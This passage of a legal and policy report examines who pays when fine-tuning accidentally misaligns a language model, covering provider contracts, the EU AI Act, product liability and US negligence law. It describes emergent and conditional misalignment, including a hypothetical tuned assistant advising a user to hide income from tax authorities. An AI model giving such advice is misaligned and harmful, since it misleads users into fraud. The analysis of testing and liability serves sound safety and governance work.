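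Providers could adopt much of this voluntarily. An appeal should start by rerunning the test, since results vary by chance, and then a person should read the flagged answers. Whoever hears the appeal needs the power to reverse the decision. OpenAI has a separate system for blocking individual users who misuse its models, and it says it can't currently unblock anyone. Customers who asked OpenAI in 2024 to reconsider rejected training files waited weeks without a reply.

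### A sample warning and rejection notice

The bookkeeping firm might see this warning before it uploads its archive:

> **Check old code before you train on it.** Training on code with security holes can occasionally make a model give harmful advice on other subjects, such as money or health. Our data check does not look for security holes. Before you upload, ask a programmer to review 100 random examples. If several are unsafe, correct the file or choose "Train with added safe examples". Test the finished model on ordinary questions as well as code, especially if your clients will use it.

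If the model later failed its release check, the firm might receive this notice, in which the figures are invented:

> **We are withholding your model under the safety section of your contract.** We asked it 400 ordinary questions, half of them during coding tasks. An automated judge flagged 19 answers, and a reviewer confirmed that 12 were harmful, ten of them from coding tasks. In one, the model advised a user who couldn't pay a tax bill to hide income. The base model gave no harmful answers. We don't think you intended this, and we can't say which examples caused it. Many replies in your file paste user input directly into database queries, which may have contributed, but deleting them may not be enough. We can retrain the model for free on a few hundred examples of secure code and test it again, though this may weaken your house style. You can also appeal within six months. If you do,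 we will repeat the test, and someone who wasn't involved in this decision will read the answers and reply within five working days. We have not charged you for this job.

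## How service contracts divide responsibility

Under most providers' standard contracts, the customer pays if a tuned model harms a third party, even if the customer's data broke no rules and the model passed the provider's tests. Providers often promise to cover copyright claims, but those promises don't extend to harm caused by a model's advice. But the injured person can still sue the provider, because they never signed the contract.

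### Tinker's terms

Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) govern Tinker and deal with fine-tuning directly. The company accepts "no responsibility or liability" to the customer for the creation of a tuned model. The customer must make sure that its data is lawful to use and "appropriate and sufficient for your fine-tuning purposes". The second requirement could matter a good deal to the bookkeeping firm. The firm broke no law by uploading old code it had written, but if that code produces a model that recommends fraud, it was hardly appropriate for the firm's purposes.

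Thinking Machines Lab has "the right (but not the obligation)" to review customers' data and use of the service, by software or by hand. Customers can also evaluate models through the service, but the results are only for their own information, so a good result does not bind the company.

The indemnity, a promise to pay someone else's losses and legal costs, is the clause most likely to cost a customer serious money. The customer must cover any claims, losses, fines and penalties that Thinking Machines Lab incurs in connection with the customer's fine-tuning or use of a model, even if the customer was not careless. The company gives no indemnity in return, not even for copyright.

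The terms also cap what each side can owe the other at $100 or the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence (roughly, extreme carelessness), fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of the law, or infringement of the other side's intellectual property. It also doesn't apply to the customer's indemnity, so the customer may have to pay an unlimited amount for outsiders' claims. With the same exceptions, neither side can claim indirect losses such as lost profits, which would probably be most of the bookkeeping firm's losses if its clients left.

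Customers who use Thinking Machines Lab's own models must also follow its *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), which covers modified versions and forbids unlicensed financial advice. A coding assistant that answered a question about tax could break this rule without the customer knowing. The policy also requires customers to tell their users about "any known material limitations or risks". Because this covers only known risks, a customer that never tests its model has little to disclose.

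### Other providers' terms

OpenAI's current services agreement took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. The OpenAI clauses in the table come from the May 2025 version, but ConductAtlas's automated summary of the current agreement still includes the 12-month cap. The table omits Microsoft and Google, which are discussed below, and Mistral, whose terms may differ.

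| | Thinking Machines Lab | OpenAI | AWS (2026) | Together AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rights in the tuned model | Company keeps its base model but doesn't claim the customer's changes | Not stated | Customer has exclusive use | Not stated |
| Who covers outsiders' claims against the provider over a harmful model | Customer | Customer, if the claim concerns its application or content | Customer | No promise by the customer |
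| Provider's cover for intellectual property claims | None | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, for listed services | US rights only, up to $1 million |
| Provider's cover for other harm by the model | None | None | None | None |
| Usual cap on liability | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees for the service at fault | 12 months' fees |
| Suspension | At any time without notice | Without notice if reasonably necessary | Immediately on giving notice | Reasonable steps to give notice first |

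Unlike the other three, AWS does not exempt gross negligence from its liability cap, though it accepts that the law may not allow every limit.

OpenAI's agreement makes customers solely responsible for judging whether a model's answers suit their purpose. A customer that skips the evaluations OpenAI recommends therefore breaks no obvious rule but is responsible for the consequences. Providers are most explicit about this for high-risk uses such as medicine. AWS holds customers responsible for any liability if they rely on its AI services alone for clinical decisions, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

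### Who owns the tuned model

AWS promises customers exclusive use of the models they tune on Bedrock, which is less than ownership. OpenAI gives customers ownership of their inputs and the model's outputs but doesn't mention the tuned model. A customer could argue that the tuned model is an output of the training service, but OpenAI reserves its rights in the service and doesn't give customers the parameters. *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, a Japanese guide to Google's terms as they stood in 2024, quotes a clause that gave customers sole access to the Google models they had tuned. Google also claimed no ownership of customers' "adapter models" as long as these contained none of its existing intellectual property. Adapter models are presumably LoRA parameters, which are useless without the base model.

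Who owns the model has little effect on who pays, because the indemnities depend on what the customer does with the service. The bookkeeping firm would owe as much if it only had the right to use the model.

The base model's maker may also have rights against the customer. For the Black Forest Labs models that Microsoft offers, the maker's terms cover fine-tuned versions. Under those terms, the customer promises Black Forest Labs directly that its application will always comply with the law, and the customer's licence ends automatically if it breaks the terms.

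### Promises about the data

Customers of OpenAI and AWS warrant that they have the rights to the data they supply, meaning they are liable if this turns out to be untrue. AWS's customers also warrant that their content won't violate its acceptable use policy. Google Cloud makes customers responsible for their data and for securing the necessary rights. These clauses were evidently written to address stolen or unlawful data. The bookkeeping firm's careless code complies with them, as would a health company's wrong answers.

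Together AI's standard terms bar customers from sending it "any financial or medical information of any nature". A health company could hardly use the service under these terms, and the bookkeeping firm would breach them as soon as a client typed in the amount of her tax bill. Thinking Machines Lab has a narrower ban, aimed at legally protected data, but it also refers to health and financial information.

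### Why copyright cover doesn't help

Several providers promise to defend customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. OpenAI withdraws this protection if the customer had no right to use its fine-tuning files or ignored relevant safety features. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* makes protection for Azure OpenAI customers depend on applying every safeguard Microsoft requires. Berry (2025), an analyst who follows the company, expects few customers to meet the conditions. Google Cloud advertises cover for claims "like copyright infringement". These protections would not help a firm whose client followed a model's bad tax advice.

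Still, the copyright promises show that providers will accept some risks that customers can't assess. A customer can't inspect the data behind a base model, so it can't tell how likely the model is to copy someone's work. It also can't tell how easily fine-tuning will misalign the model. A provider could offer similar protection against emergent misalignment, on condition that the customer reviewed a sample of its data and ran the recommended tests.

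A promise to cover emergent misalignment would need carefully written exceptions. AWS refuses to cover infringement that would not have occurred "but for" the customer's fine-tuning. Emergent misalignment never occurs without fine-tuning, so under the same exception the provider would never have to pay.

Cost is a bigger obstacle. The earlier calculation of the cost of blocking used invented figures of a 0.2% chance that a model that passed is misaligned and $100,000 of harm if it is. On those figures, cover for the bookkeeping assistant would cost about $200, more than the average training job in Egler and colleagues' experiment. Cover for the public medical chatbot would cost about $4,000. A provider would have to base each customer's price on how they planned to use the model, and nobody yet knows the real base rate of misalignment.

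Customers get even less protection for features that are still in testing. OpenAI accepts no liability for these features. Google Cloud gives no indemnity for them and limits its liability to at most $25,000. In an archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the limit was $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever was less. A customer should therefore check whether fine-tuning for its chosen base model is still in preview.

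### Suspending a model

The contracts let providers act quickly against a dangerous model, even if the customer has done nothing wrong. OpenAI can suspend a service whose use creates a "credible risk of harm". It must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, keep the suspension narrow, and restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. AWS can suspend a customer whose use of a service could expose anyone to liability. ConductAtlas reports that Google gives customers 24 hours to fix breaches of its acceptable use policy.

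Thinking Machines Lab's terms let it suspend access at any time without notice, which is hard to reconcile with another clause that lists specific grounds for suspension, such as a security risk, and promises reasonable efforts to give written notice. The company accepts no liability for losses a suspension causes the customer, who must still pay any fees that fall due during it. The company therefore loses very little if it suspends a harmless model by mistake.

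### Who pays for the bookkeeping firm's assistant

Suppose one of the bookkeeping firm's clients is a tax preparer. She asks the assistant about a customer who can't pay a tax bill, and the assistant recommends hiding income. She passes on the advice, and the customer loses $80,000 and sues her, the firm and the provider. The firm's training data broke no rule, and the model passed the provider's release check. The firm paid the provider $3,000 in the past year. The provider spends $40,000 on lawyers, and a court orders it to pay the $80,000. A court might not rule this way, but if it does, the contract determines who bears the cost.

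| Loss | Under OpenAI's terms | Under Together AI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's legal costs ($40,000) | Firm | Provider |
| Damages the provider has to pay ($80,000) | Firm | Provider |
| Any damages the firm has to pay | Firm | Firm |
| Firm's lost business | Firm | Firm |

Under OpenAI's contract, the firm owes $120,000 because it promised to cover outsiders' claims related to its own applications, including the assistant. The $3,000 cap doesn't apply to this indemnity. The firm can control OpenAI's defence, but that is awkward when only OpenAI knows how it trained the base model and tested the tuned one.

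The firm could try to recover its losses from OpenAI, which warrants that its services work substantially as its documentation describes. But OpenAI ran the release check that its guide describes. If OpenAI had skipped the check, the firm would have a reasonable claim for breach of contract, capped at $3,000 unless the firm could show gross negligence or wilful misconduct. This warranty also gives a provider a reason to keep its documentation vague, since skipping a test it never described wouldn't breach the warranty.

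Together AI's terms give a different result because the indemnification clause does not require the customer to indemnify Together AI. Together AI would bear the $120,000 unless the law let it recover a share from the firm. It could argue that the firm broke the ban on financial information when the tax preparer described her customer's debts. But the cap applies to both sides, so Together AI could normally recover no more than $3,000 for that breach.

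AWS's and Thinking Machines Lab's terms would lead to much the same result as OpenAI's. If the injured customer's lawyers demanded records from AWS, it would also charge the firm for its employees' time at its own hourly rates.

None of these results changes if the model passed the release check. But if the model failed and the provider released it anyway, the firm could argue that the provider had been grossly negligent and that the cap no longer applied.

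A powerful customer can get better terms. The version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government approved for its own use in April 2026 doesn't require the customer to indemnify OpenAI, and its liability cap doesn't apply to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. These terms reflect both the government's bargaining power and US law, which generally prevents federal agencies from promising open-ended indemnities. The bookkeeping firm would probably have accepted the standard terms by clicking a button.

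### People outside the contract

A contract binds only the parties to it. The cap limits what the provider owes the firm, but the tax preparer's customer never agreed to it and can claim the full $80,000 from the provider. If the provider then seeks reimbursement from the firm, that claim involves only the two of them.

The injured customer can't rely on the contract either, because OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab both exclude third-party rights. The customer therefore couldn't sue OpenAI under it for failing to test the model as its documentation describes, even though the test might have prevented the loss.

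An indemnity is also worth only what the customer can pay. If a customer's medical chatbot did $2 million of harm and the customer had $200,000 in assets and insurance, the provider could have to pay the remaining $1.8 million. The standard terms therefore protect providers least against small customers, who are also the least likely to be able to test a model properly. This gives providers a financial reason to check small customers' models carefully, regardless of the contract's terms.

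### Whether the customer should bear the risk

There is a good case for making the customer pay. The bookkeeping firm knew its code was old and unreviewed, and it decided to let clients use a coding assistant for general help. It can also read its clients' conversations. If providers paid for every accident, customers would have less reason to review their data, and careful customers would pay higher prices to cover careless ones.

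But the firm had no reason to connect database queries with tax advice. The provider knows the base model, or can at least test it, and OpenAI's own researchers have studied emergent misalignment. It is hard to argue that a customer knowingly accepted a risk that the provider knew about and left out of its fine-tuning guides.

The standard terms seem fair for faults that the customer could have found, such as a medical chatbot repeating wrong answers from its training file. They are harder to defend when a model misbehaves on subjects its training data didn't cover. A contract could make the customer responsible for the trained task and split the cost of other harm between customer and provider, though the two would argue about where the task ended. They might disagree about whether bad tax advice given during a coding job was part of it.

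### A right to look without a duty to look

Some lawyers would defend giving Thinking Machines Lab "the right (but not the obligation)" to monitor as a way to encourage checks. Without those words, a provider that screened some files might seem to have promised to screen them all, so its safest course would be to screen none. The clause lets the company try a check without guaranteeing that it will catch everything.

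However, the clause gives the provider no incentive to test the model, and other parts of the contract may leave it worse off if it finds a problem. A provider that tests a model, sees it recommend fraud and releases it anyway risks losing the protection of the cap, while one that never tested the model could more easily claim ignorance. The customer's duty to disclose "known" risks gives the customer the same reason to avoid testing.

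This probably won't stop providers from checking, since OpenAI and Microsoft test tuned models anyway. They have reputations to protect, and an indemnity from a small customer may be worth little. The effect is likely to be stronger on tests that a provider hasn't adopted, such as tests for emergent misalignment, because customers don't yet expect them.

Promises of confidentiality can also make misalignment harder to study. AWS promises not to access or use a customer's tuned model except to provide the service or comply with the law. OpenAI won't use customers' content to improve its services unless they agree. These protections are valuable, but they may prevent a provider from sampling customers' models to find out how many are misaligned, or from using customers' files to develop a better test. A provider could ask for permission to do both when a customer signs up, and promise in return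 to report anything dangerous it finds in that customer's model. This would be a much smaller commitment than a duty to monitor every model, and it would stop the provider from keeping quiet about faults it finds.

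## How the law divides responsibility

In the European Union and the United States, someone harmed by a tuned model can sue the customer and the provider, but the law rarely requires either company to test the model first. The EU's AI Act almost never treats ordinary fine-tuning as creating a new model. New EU product liability rules start on 9 December 2026 and will make it harder for a provider that hosts a tuned model to escape claims for physical injury, though they don't cover purely financial losses. American claims will mostly depend on general negligence and product liability law.

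### Fine-tuning under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. A company that develops such a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name is a "model provider", whether or not it sells fine-tuning. Model providers must document how they built the model, share information with companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act treats the most capable models as a "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents.

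The Act doesn't specify when a customer that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of the resulting model. In its July guidelines, the European Commission (2025) took the view that this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the customer's fine-tuning used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

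Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near that. A common estimate of training computation, counted in single arithmetic steps (FLOP), is

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments processed

Suppose a base model has 70 billion parameters and its maker trained it on 15 trillion word fragments. That took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The bookkeeping firm trains for three epochs on 6,000 examples of about 500 fragments each, or about 9 million fragments in total. The firm would need more than three billion examples to reach the threshold.

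A modifier that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fallback threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP if the base model poses systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. The table applies both tests to the same 70-billion-parameter model, which falls below the systemic-risk level.

| | Bookkeeping firm | Large company's archive | Company teaching the model a new language |
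|---|---|---|---|
| Word fragments processed | 9 million | 3 billion | 100 billion |
| Computation (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10^18 | 1.3 × 10^21 | 4.2 × 10^22 |
| Share of main threshold | 0.0002% | 0.06% | 2% |
| Share of fallback threshold | 0.01% | 4% | 126% |

The company in the last column could become a model provider only because the base model's maker kept its training figures secret. For nearly everyone else, both tests give the same answer. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become model providers only in exceptional circumstances. It adds that the guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. However, the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

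The amount of computation used in fine-tuning is a poor guide to emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues caused with 6,000 examples. Hacker and Holweg, scholars of law and management, make this objection to the computation threshold in *The regulation of fine-tuning*. They would keep the threshold but add "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong and for whom. A customer whose scan revealed a major new risk would become a model provider however little computation it had used.

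Hacker and Holweg's proposal would catch a company that trained a chatbot on hate speech, but it might well miss the bookkeeping firm. They expect well-curated industrial data to raise few concerns, and a manager who saw a folder of database code would probably agree. To catch the firm, the scan would have to include questioning the tuned model, which Hacker and Holweg recommend separately.

Even if the firm became a model provider, it could meet all its duties in that role and still release an assistant that recommends fraud. Those duties would cover only the modification, and if the model posed no systemic risk, they would be limited to documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the new training data.

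### Who modifies a model on a hosted service

The customer chooses the data, but the provider runs the training and often keeps the parameters, so it isn't obvious which of them modifies the model. In a footnote to its guidelines, the European Commission leaves this to be assessed case by case. It suggests control over the parameters may matter, and gives fine-tuning through a programming interface as an example.

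On that approach, OpenAI could be the modifier of its own models. The one-third threshold would then not apply, because it covers only outsiders. The law firm Orrick explains in its *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that later training by or on behalf of the original model provider belongs to the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI's duty to assess systemic risk would arguably extend to its customers' versions. A weakness that misaligned thousands of customers' models might be such a risk, though a single firm's bad tax advice hardly would be.

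A Tinker customer looks more like a modifier, since it writes the training program and can download the resulting model. When AWS tunes Anthropic's model, its position is unclear because it controls the tuned parameters but didn't make the original model.

### High-risk uses and the delayed timetable

Stricter rules apply to AI systems for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on an existing one, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The bookkeeping firm's coding assistant isn't high-risk, but if the firm used it to screen job applicants, the firm would become responsible for making it comply with the stricter rules.

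The original supplier then stops being the provider of that system but has to help the new one. Since amendments in 2026, this help includes technical documentation, access for testing and information about "known limitations and failure modes". Emergent misalignment is arguably one of these, so some customers would get the warning that fine-tuning guides omit. But a supplier can avoid the duty by clearly ruling out high-risk use. Companies that supply models, tools or services for a high-risk system, probably including hosted fine-tuning services, must also agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and access they will give.

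Customers can't rely on these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has delayed compliance with the high-risk rules until late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the think tank CERRE. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the delay allows time for technical standards. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is also preparing guidelines on the supply chain and on what makes a modification substantial.

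The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make older models comply. So far the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### The new Product Liability Directive

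The AI Act lets regulators penalise companies but doesn't itself compensate victims. An injured person in the EU can seek compensation under *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault. As corrected in May 2026, the directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still govern earlier products. A substantially modified product counts as new, so retraining an old model could bring it under the new rules.

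The Directive expressly covers software, including software that people use over the internet. Its recitals, which explain its purpose, class developers of AI systems as manufacturers. But the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, so a defendant could argue that bad advice is only information. The defect is probably in the software that produced the advice, but a court would have to decide.

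The type of loss matters even more. The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, with exceptions for professional use. It doesn't cover purely financial loss. A patient poisoned by following a medical chatbot's advice could therefore claim under the Directive. The bookkeeping client ruined by tax fraud would instead have to rely on her contract with the firm or on national law, where she would usually have to prove fault.

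Suppose a health company tunes a model on OpenAI's service and the resulting chatbot injures a patient. The health company is a manufacturer because it had the chatbot made and sells it under its own name. OpenAI could be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. If both are liable, the patient can recover the full amount from either company, and neither can limit her claim by contract. The indemnities in OpenAI's terms would affect only how the two companies divide the damages between them.

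OpenAI's usual defence would be that the base model was sound when it first went on sale. The Directive blocks this defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control, which includes modifications it carries out itself or authorises others to make. OpenAI runs the training itself. It also hosts the model and can update it, which counts as control even after the sale.

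OpenAI would have a better argument under a defence for component makers, which applies when the defect results from instructions given by the finished product's manufacturer. It could argue that the training file was the health company's instructions. That seems fair if the chatbot repeats a wrong dose from the file. It is less convincing if training on wrong doses made the chatbot encourage violence, because the health company never asked for that and OpenAI's model generalised from wrong doses to violence.

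A customer that trains an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers is in a weaker position. If it substantially modifies the model outside the original maker's control, it becomes the manufacturer of the new version. It can escape liability by showing that the defect is in a part it didn't change, but this defence works better for machines than for neural networks, because training a model on code can alter parameters it also uses to answer questions about tax.

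### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Manufacturers have a defence if scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. According to the European Union's recitals, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the company knew. A provider could hardly call emergent misalignment undiscoverable after February 2025, when Betley and colleagues released their experiment. The relevant period also lasts for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, so a company that hosts a tuned model for three years has to keep up with research throughout that time.

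The defence might survive for a fault that appears only after an unusual cue. A provider could show that it had tested the model with the best methods known at the time, and that no known test would have found the fault. The patient could reply that the danger was well known even if this instance was hard to find. *Conditional misalignment* helps the patient, because it describes hidden faults and shows that prompts resembling the training data can reveal some of them. Member states may keep or introduce laws that remove the defence, subject to conditions, so the result could differ between countries.

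Warnings offer manufacturers little protection. The recitals rule out escaping liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product". A provider should still warn customers about emergent misalignment, but a court won't treat an unsafe chatbot as safe because it came with a warning.

### Negligence in the United States

American claims over a fine-tuned model would often start with negligence. California's Civil Code, for example, makes people responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, according to a summary by the state's Senate Judiciary Committee. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm.

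American judges sometimes decide what care was reasonable with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

B < P · L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. The invented figures from the earlier cost calculation show how this could work. For 10,000 models like the bookkeeping assistant, a quick test followed by a full one cost about $12 per model, and its mistaken blocks cost customers another $10 per model on average. It prevented about $360 of expected harm per model, so skipping it would look careless. Giving every model the full test had a burden of $399 and prevented $400 of harm, so a reasonable company could go either way.

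The formula depends on the base rate of misalignment, which nobody has measured. It also doesn't help claimants whose type of loss the law excludes. American courts are generally reluctant to make a careless company pay for a stranger's purely financial loss, so the victim of bad tax advice would again have a harder case than an injured patient.

### Defective designs, missing warnings and components

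Product liability law gives American claimants another way to recover damages if a court accepts that a tuned model is a product and not a service. Courts have classified software inconsistently. Many follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a 1998 summary of the law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars.

Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and omitting it made the product unreasonably dangerous. A claimant's lawyer could point to Kaczér and colleagues' selected safe examples, which prevented most misalignment on general questions with few drawbacks. The provider could answer that the result came from a small open-weight model and that nobody has shown it on the provider's own models. It could add that the safe examples did not improve advice in the trained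 field. If a medical chatbot's medical advice caused the injury, that last argument would be hard to rebut.

A product can also be defective because it lacks a reasonable warning. The main fine-tuning guides don't mention emergent misalignment, which helps the claimant. But she would have to show that a warning would have made a difference. A customer that ignored advice to run its own evaluations might have ignored a warning too.

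Providers may argue that they supply only a component. The Restatement generally protects companies that sell a sound component to someone who builds a dangerous product with it, since a steel mill can't check every machine that contains its steel. The protection ends if the component was itself defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the product's design and this made the product defective. A hosted fine-tuning provider does much more than a steel mill, because it makes the tuned model on its own computers, but it doesn't choose the data or decide who will use the assistant. Customers of Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker make more of the decisions themselves, so the company has a better claim to the protection than OpenAI does.

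### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) announced the governor's signature in October 2025, and the law has applied since January 2026.

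AB 316 covers the base model's maker, the provider and the customer, so none of them can argue in court that the assistant caused the harm on its own. But the law doesn't make any of them liable. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame each other. The bookkeeping firm could argue that nobody in its position would expect old database code to produce advice about tax fraud. Mondaq's *California eliminates the autonomous AI defense* describes the ban as narrow but targeted, which seems right.

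### Bills on AI product liability

The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in September 2025, is the main federal proposal described in recent legal commentary. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in mid-2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act*. It would treat AI systems as products, settling the argument about whether they are. Developers would be liable for defective design, missing warnings and broken promises about the product. They would also be liable for unreasonably dangerous products even if they had taken "all possible care", according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

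A company that uses or operates an AI system would take on a developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section*. Under the committee's bill text, a modification is substantial only if the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. A company that sells fine-tuning both authorises and anticipates its customers' modifications, so it would remain liable for most accidents on its own service. The customer would take on a developer's liability mainly if it did something the service wasn't meant for.

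The bill would also invalidate contract terms that unreasonably limit liability for harm from an AI system, and Thinking Machines Lab's liability cap would clearly be open to challenge on that ground.

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, could lead to the opposite result. An operator that made a "material and substantial change" would be liable as a developer, and the official summary doesn't exempt changes the developer expected. If a court decided that making a model broadly malicious was a substantial change, the bookkeeping firm would be liable as the developer of a model it had never been able to inspect.

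### What the research does to foreseeability

Before February 2025, a provider could plausibly say that nobody expected training on code to affect advice about money. A large AI company can no longer say this believably, because OpenAI's researchers have reproduced the effect and Thinking Machines Lab has offered grants to study it. Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so a provider wouldn't escape liability by showing that the exact mechanism is still unknown.

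The same research also helps providers, because Wang and colleagues' results on real programmers' code were fairly reassuring. A provider could concede that the harm was foreseeable but argue that it was too unlikely to justify an expensive test. That argument is reasonable for the bookkeeping firm's code but much weaker for a file of wrong medical answers.

A court would judge the customer by what a sensible business in its position would know. Few bookkeeping companies read machine learning papers, and this one wouldn't have learned of the danger from the provider's guides. A court would be less lenient with a health company that had its own AI engineers. Any customer would struggle to defend itself if it had seen the assistant give malicious answers and kept it running, because the risk would then be obvious without any research.

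### Whether running a check creates a duty

Some providers may worry that testing models voluntarily will expose them to claims if the tests are poor. American law does have such a rule, set out in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). A company that takes on a service to protect other people can be liable for physical harm if it performs the service carelessly and at least one of three other conditions is met: the carelessness increased the danger, the company had taken over someone else's duty to the victim, or somebody relied on the service.

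Reliance is the most likely of these to arise in fine-tuning. A health company might skip its own tests because its model had passed the provider's release check, and a patient might then be injured. The provider's defense would depend on what it had told the health company. If it had said only that the model passed a test for violent and sexual content, the health company would have had no good reason to rely on that result for medical safety. If it had called the model safe, the health company's reliance would be much easier to defend. A provider can therefore reduce this risk without stopping its testing, by describing the test accurately.

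A provider that stopped testing would face a different risk, because a claimant could argue that it was negligent not to run a cheap test that would have prevented the injury.

The EU Directive gives providers less reason to avoid testing, because a manufacturer is liable for a defect whether or not it looked for one. Test records matter mainly as evidence. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if the company refuses. It will also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Companies can rebut these presumptions, but a provider that keeps only a pass or fail verdict, as Microsoft does, may have little evidence for a rebuttal.

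### Liability for the provider, the customer or both

Hacker and Holweg would divide liability by comparing the fine-tuned model with its base model. If the base model doesn't produce the harmful answer at a statistically significant rate, the company that fine-tuned it is liable. If the base model produces it too, its maker is liable, and if both contributed, the victim can recover damages from either. To make the comparison easier, they suggest a voluntary archive of original models. Under new legislation, a maker that had deposited no copy could then be presumed at fault unless it proved otherwise.

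The test is simple and would work well for many faults. For emergent misalignment, it would nearly always assign responsibility to the customer, because the base model behaves well until it is trained on the customer's data. But the same data misaligns some base models and not others, so the choice of base model is also a cause. A fairer test would be to train a second base model on the same data. If that model behaved well, the first model's weakness would be a cause along with the customer's data.

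Hacker and Holweg say in a footnote that their rule assumes the original maker has no control over the tuned model and has given users adequate instructions. OpenAI has a good deal of control over the models it hosts, and its fine-tuning guides don't mention emergent misalignment. By Hacker and Holweg's reasoning, OpenAI could therefore share liability for a customer's accident, whereas the maker of an open-weight model that a customer tuned elsewhere could more easily avoid it.

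Another of their arguments favours putting more of the burden on providers. In discussing which models the AI Act should cover, they rely on the principle that whoever can prevent harm most cheaply should have the duty to do so. They point out that one developer can fix a problem at its source so that a thousand companies don't each have to fix it. The same is true of a fine-tuning service. OpenAI could build one good test for emergent misalignment and run it on every customer's model, while the bookkeeping firm would have to learn about the problem and build a test for a single assistant.

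The customer is still better placed to check its own data and decide who may use the assistant. Shared liability therefore seems best, with the customer answering mainly for errors that its training file taught directly and the provider for much of the unexpected damage elsewhere. Hacker and Holweg propose something close to this for negligence claims. They would require each company to take precautions that are reasonable given its control over the system.

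It is uncertain whether any court has decided a case about a model that a customer misaligned by accident. No court can have applied the new Directive yet, because it doesn't apply until 9 December. The closest precedent that Hacker and Holweg discuss is a 2013 judgment by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about Google's autocomplete, which had suggested defamatory search terms next to people's names. The court held that Google had to take reasonable steps once it knew about a harmful suggestion, even though software had generated it. If courts treat fine-tuned models the same way, a provider that receives a credible complaint about a customer's assistant will have to investigate, even if its contract says it has no obligation to monitor.

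## How other platforms vet what customers build

Fine-tuning providers can usefully copy some app store practices, such as combining automated and human review and publishing the number of rejections. Model-sharing sites and cloud hosts are less helpful examples because they mostly wait for someone to complain. Hosts can wait because the law largely protects them from liability for what customers put on their machines. That protection probably doesn't cover a company that trains a customer's model and then runs it.

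### Apple's review before publication

Apple checks every app and update before it appears on the App Store, using both human reviewers and AI, according to MacRumors' *Apple Provides Update on App Store, Highlights Key 2025 Safety Stats* (2026). It compares each submission with published guidelines on safety, performance, business, design and law. The 2025 figures below come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and the 2024 figures from 9to5Mac's *Apple shares full App Store Transparency Report for 2024*. The 2023 figures are calculated from the growth rates 9to5Mac gives.

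| Year | Submissions | Rejections | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 6.9 million | about 1.8 million | 26% |
| 2024 | 7,771,599 | 1,931,400 | 25% |
| 2025 | 9,100,620 | 2,093,244 | 23% |

Most rejections have little to do with danger. In 2025, 65% cited the performance guidelines, which cover faults such as crashes and unfinished features, and only 7% cited the safety guidelines. (A rejection can cite more than one.)

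Developers usually respond to a rejection by changing the app and resubmitting it. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them, equal to 18% of the year's rejections. The figure doesn't separate apps that developers fixed from apps that Apple had rejected by mistake.

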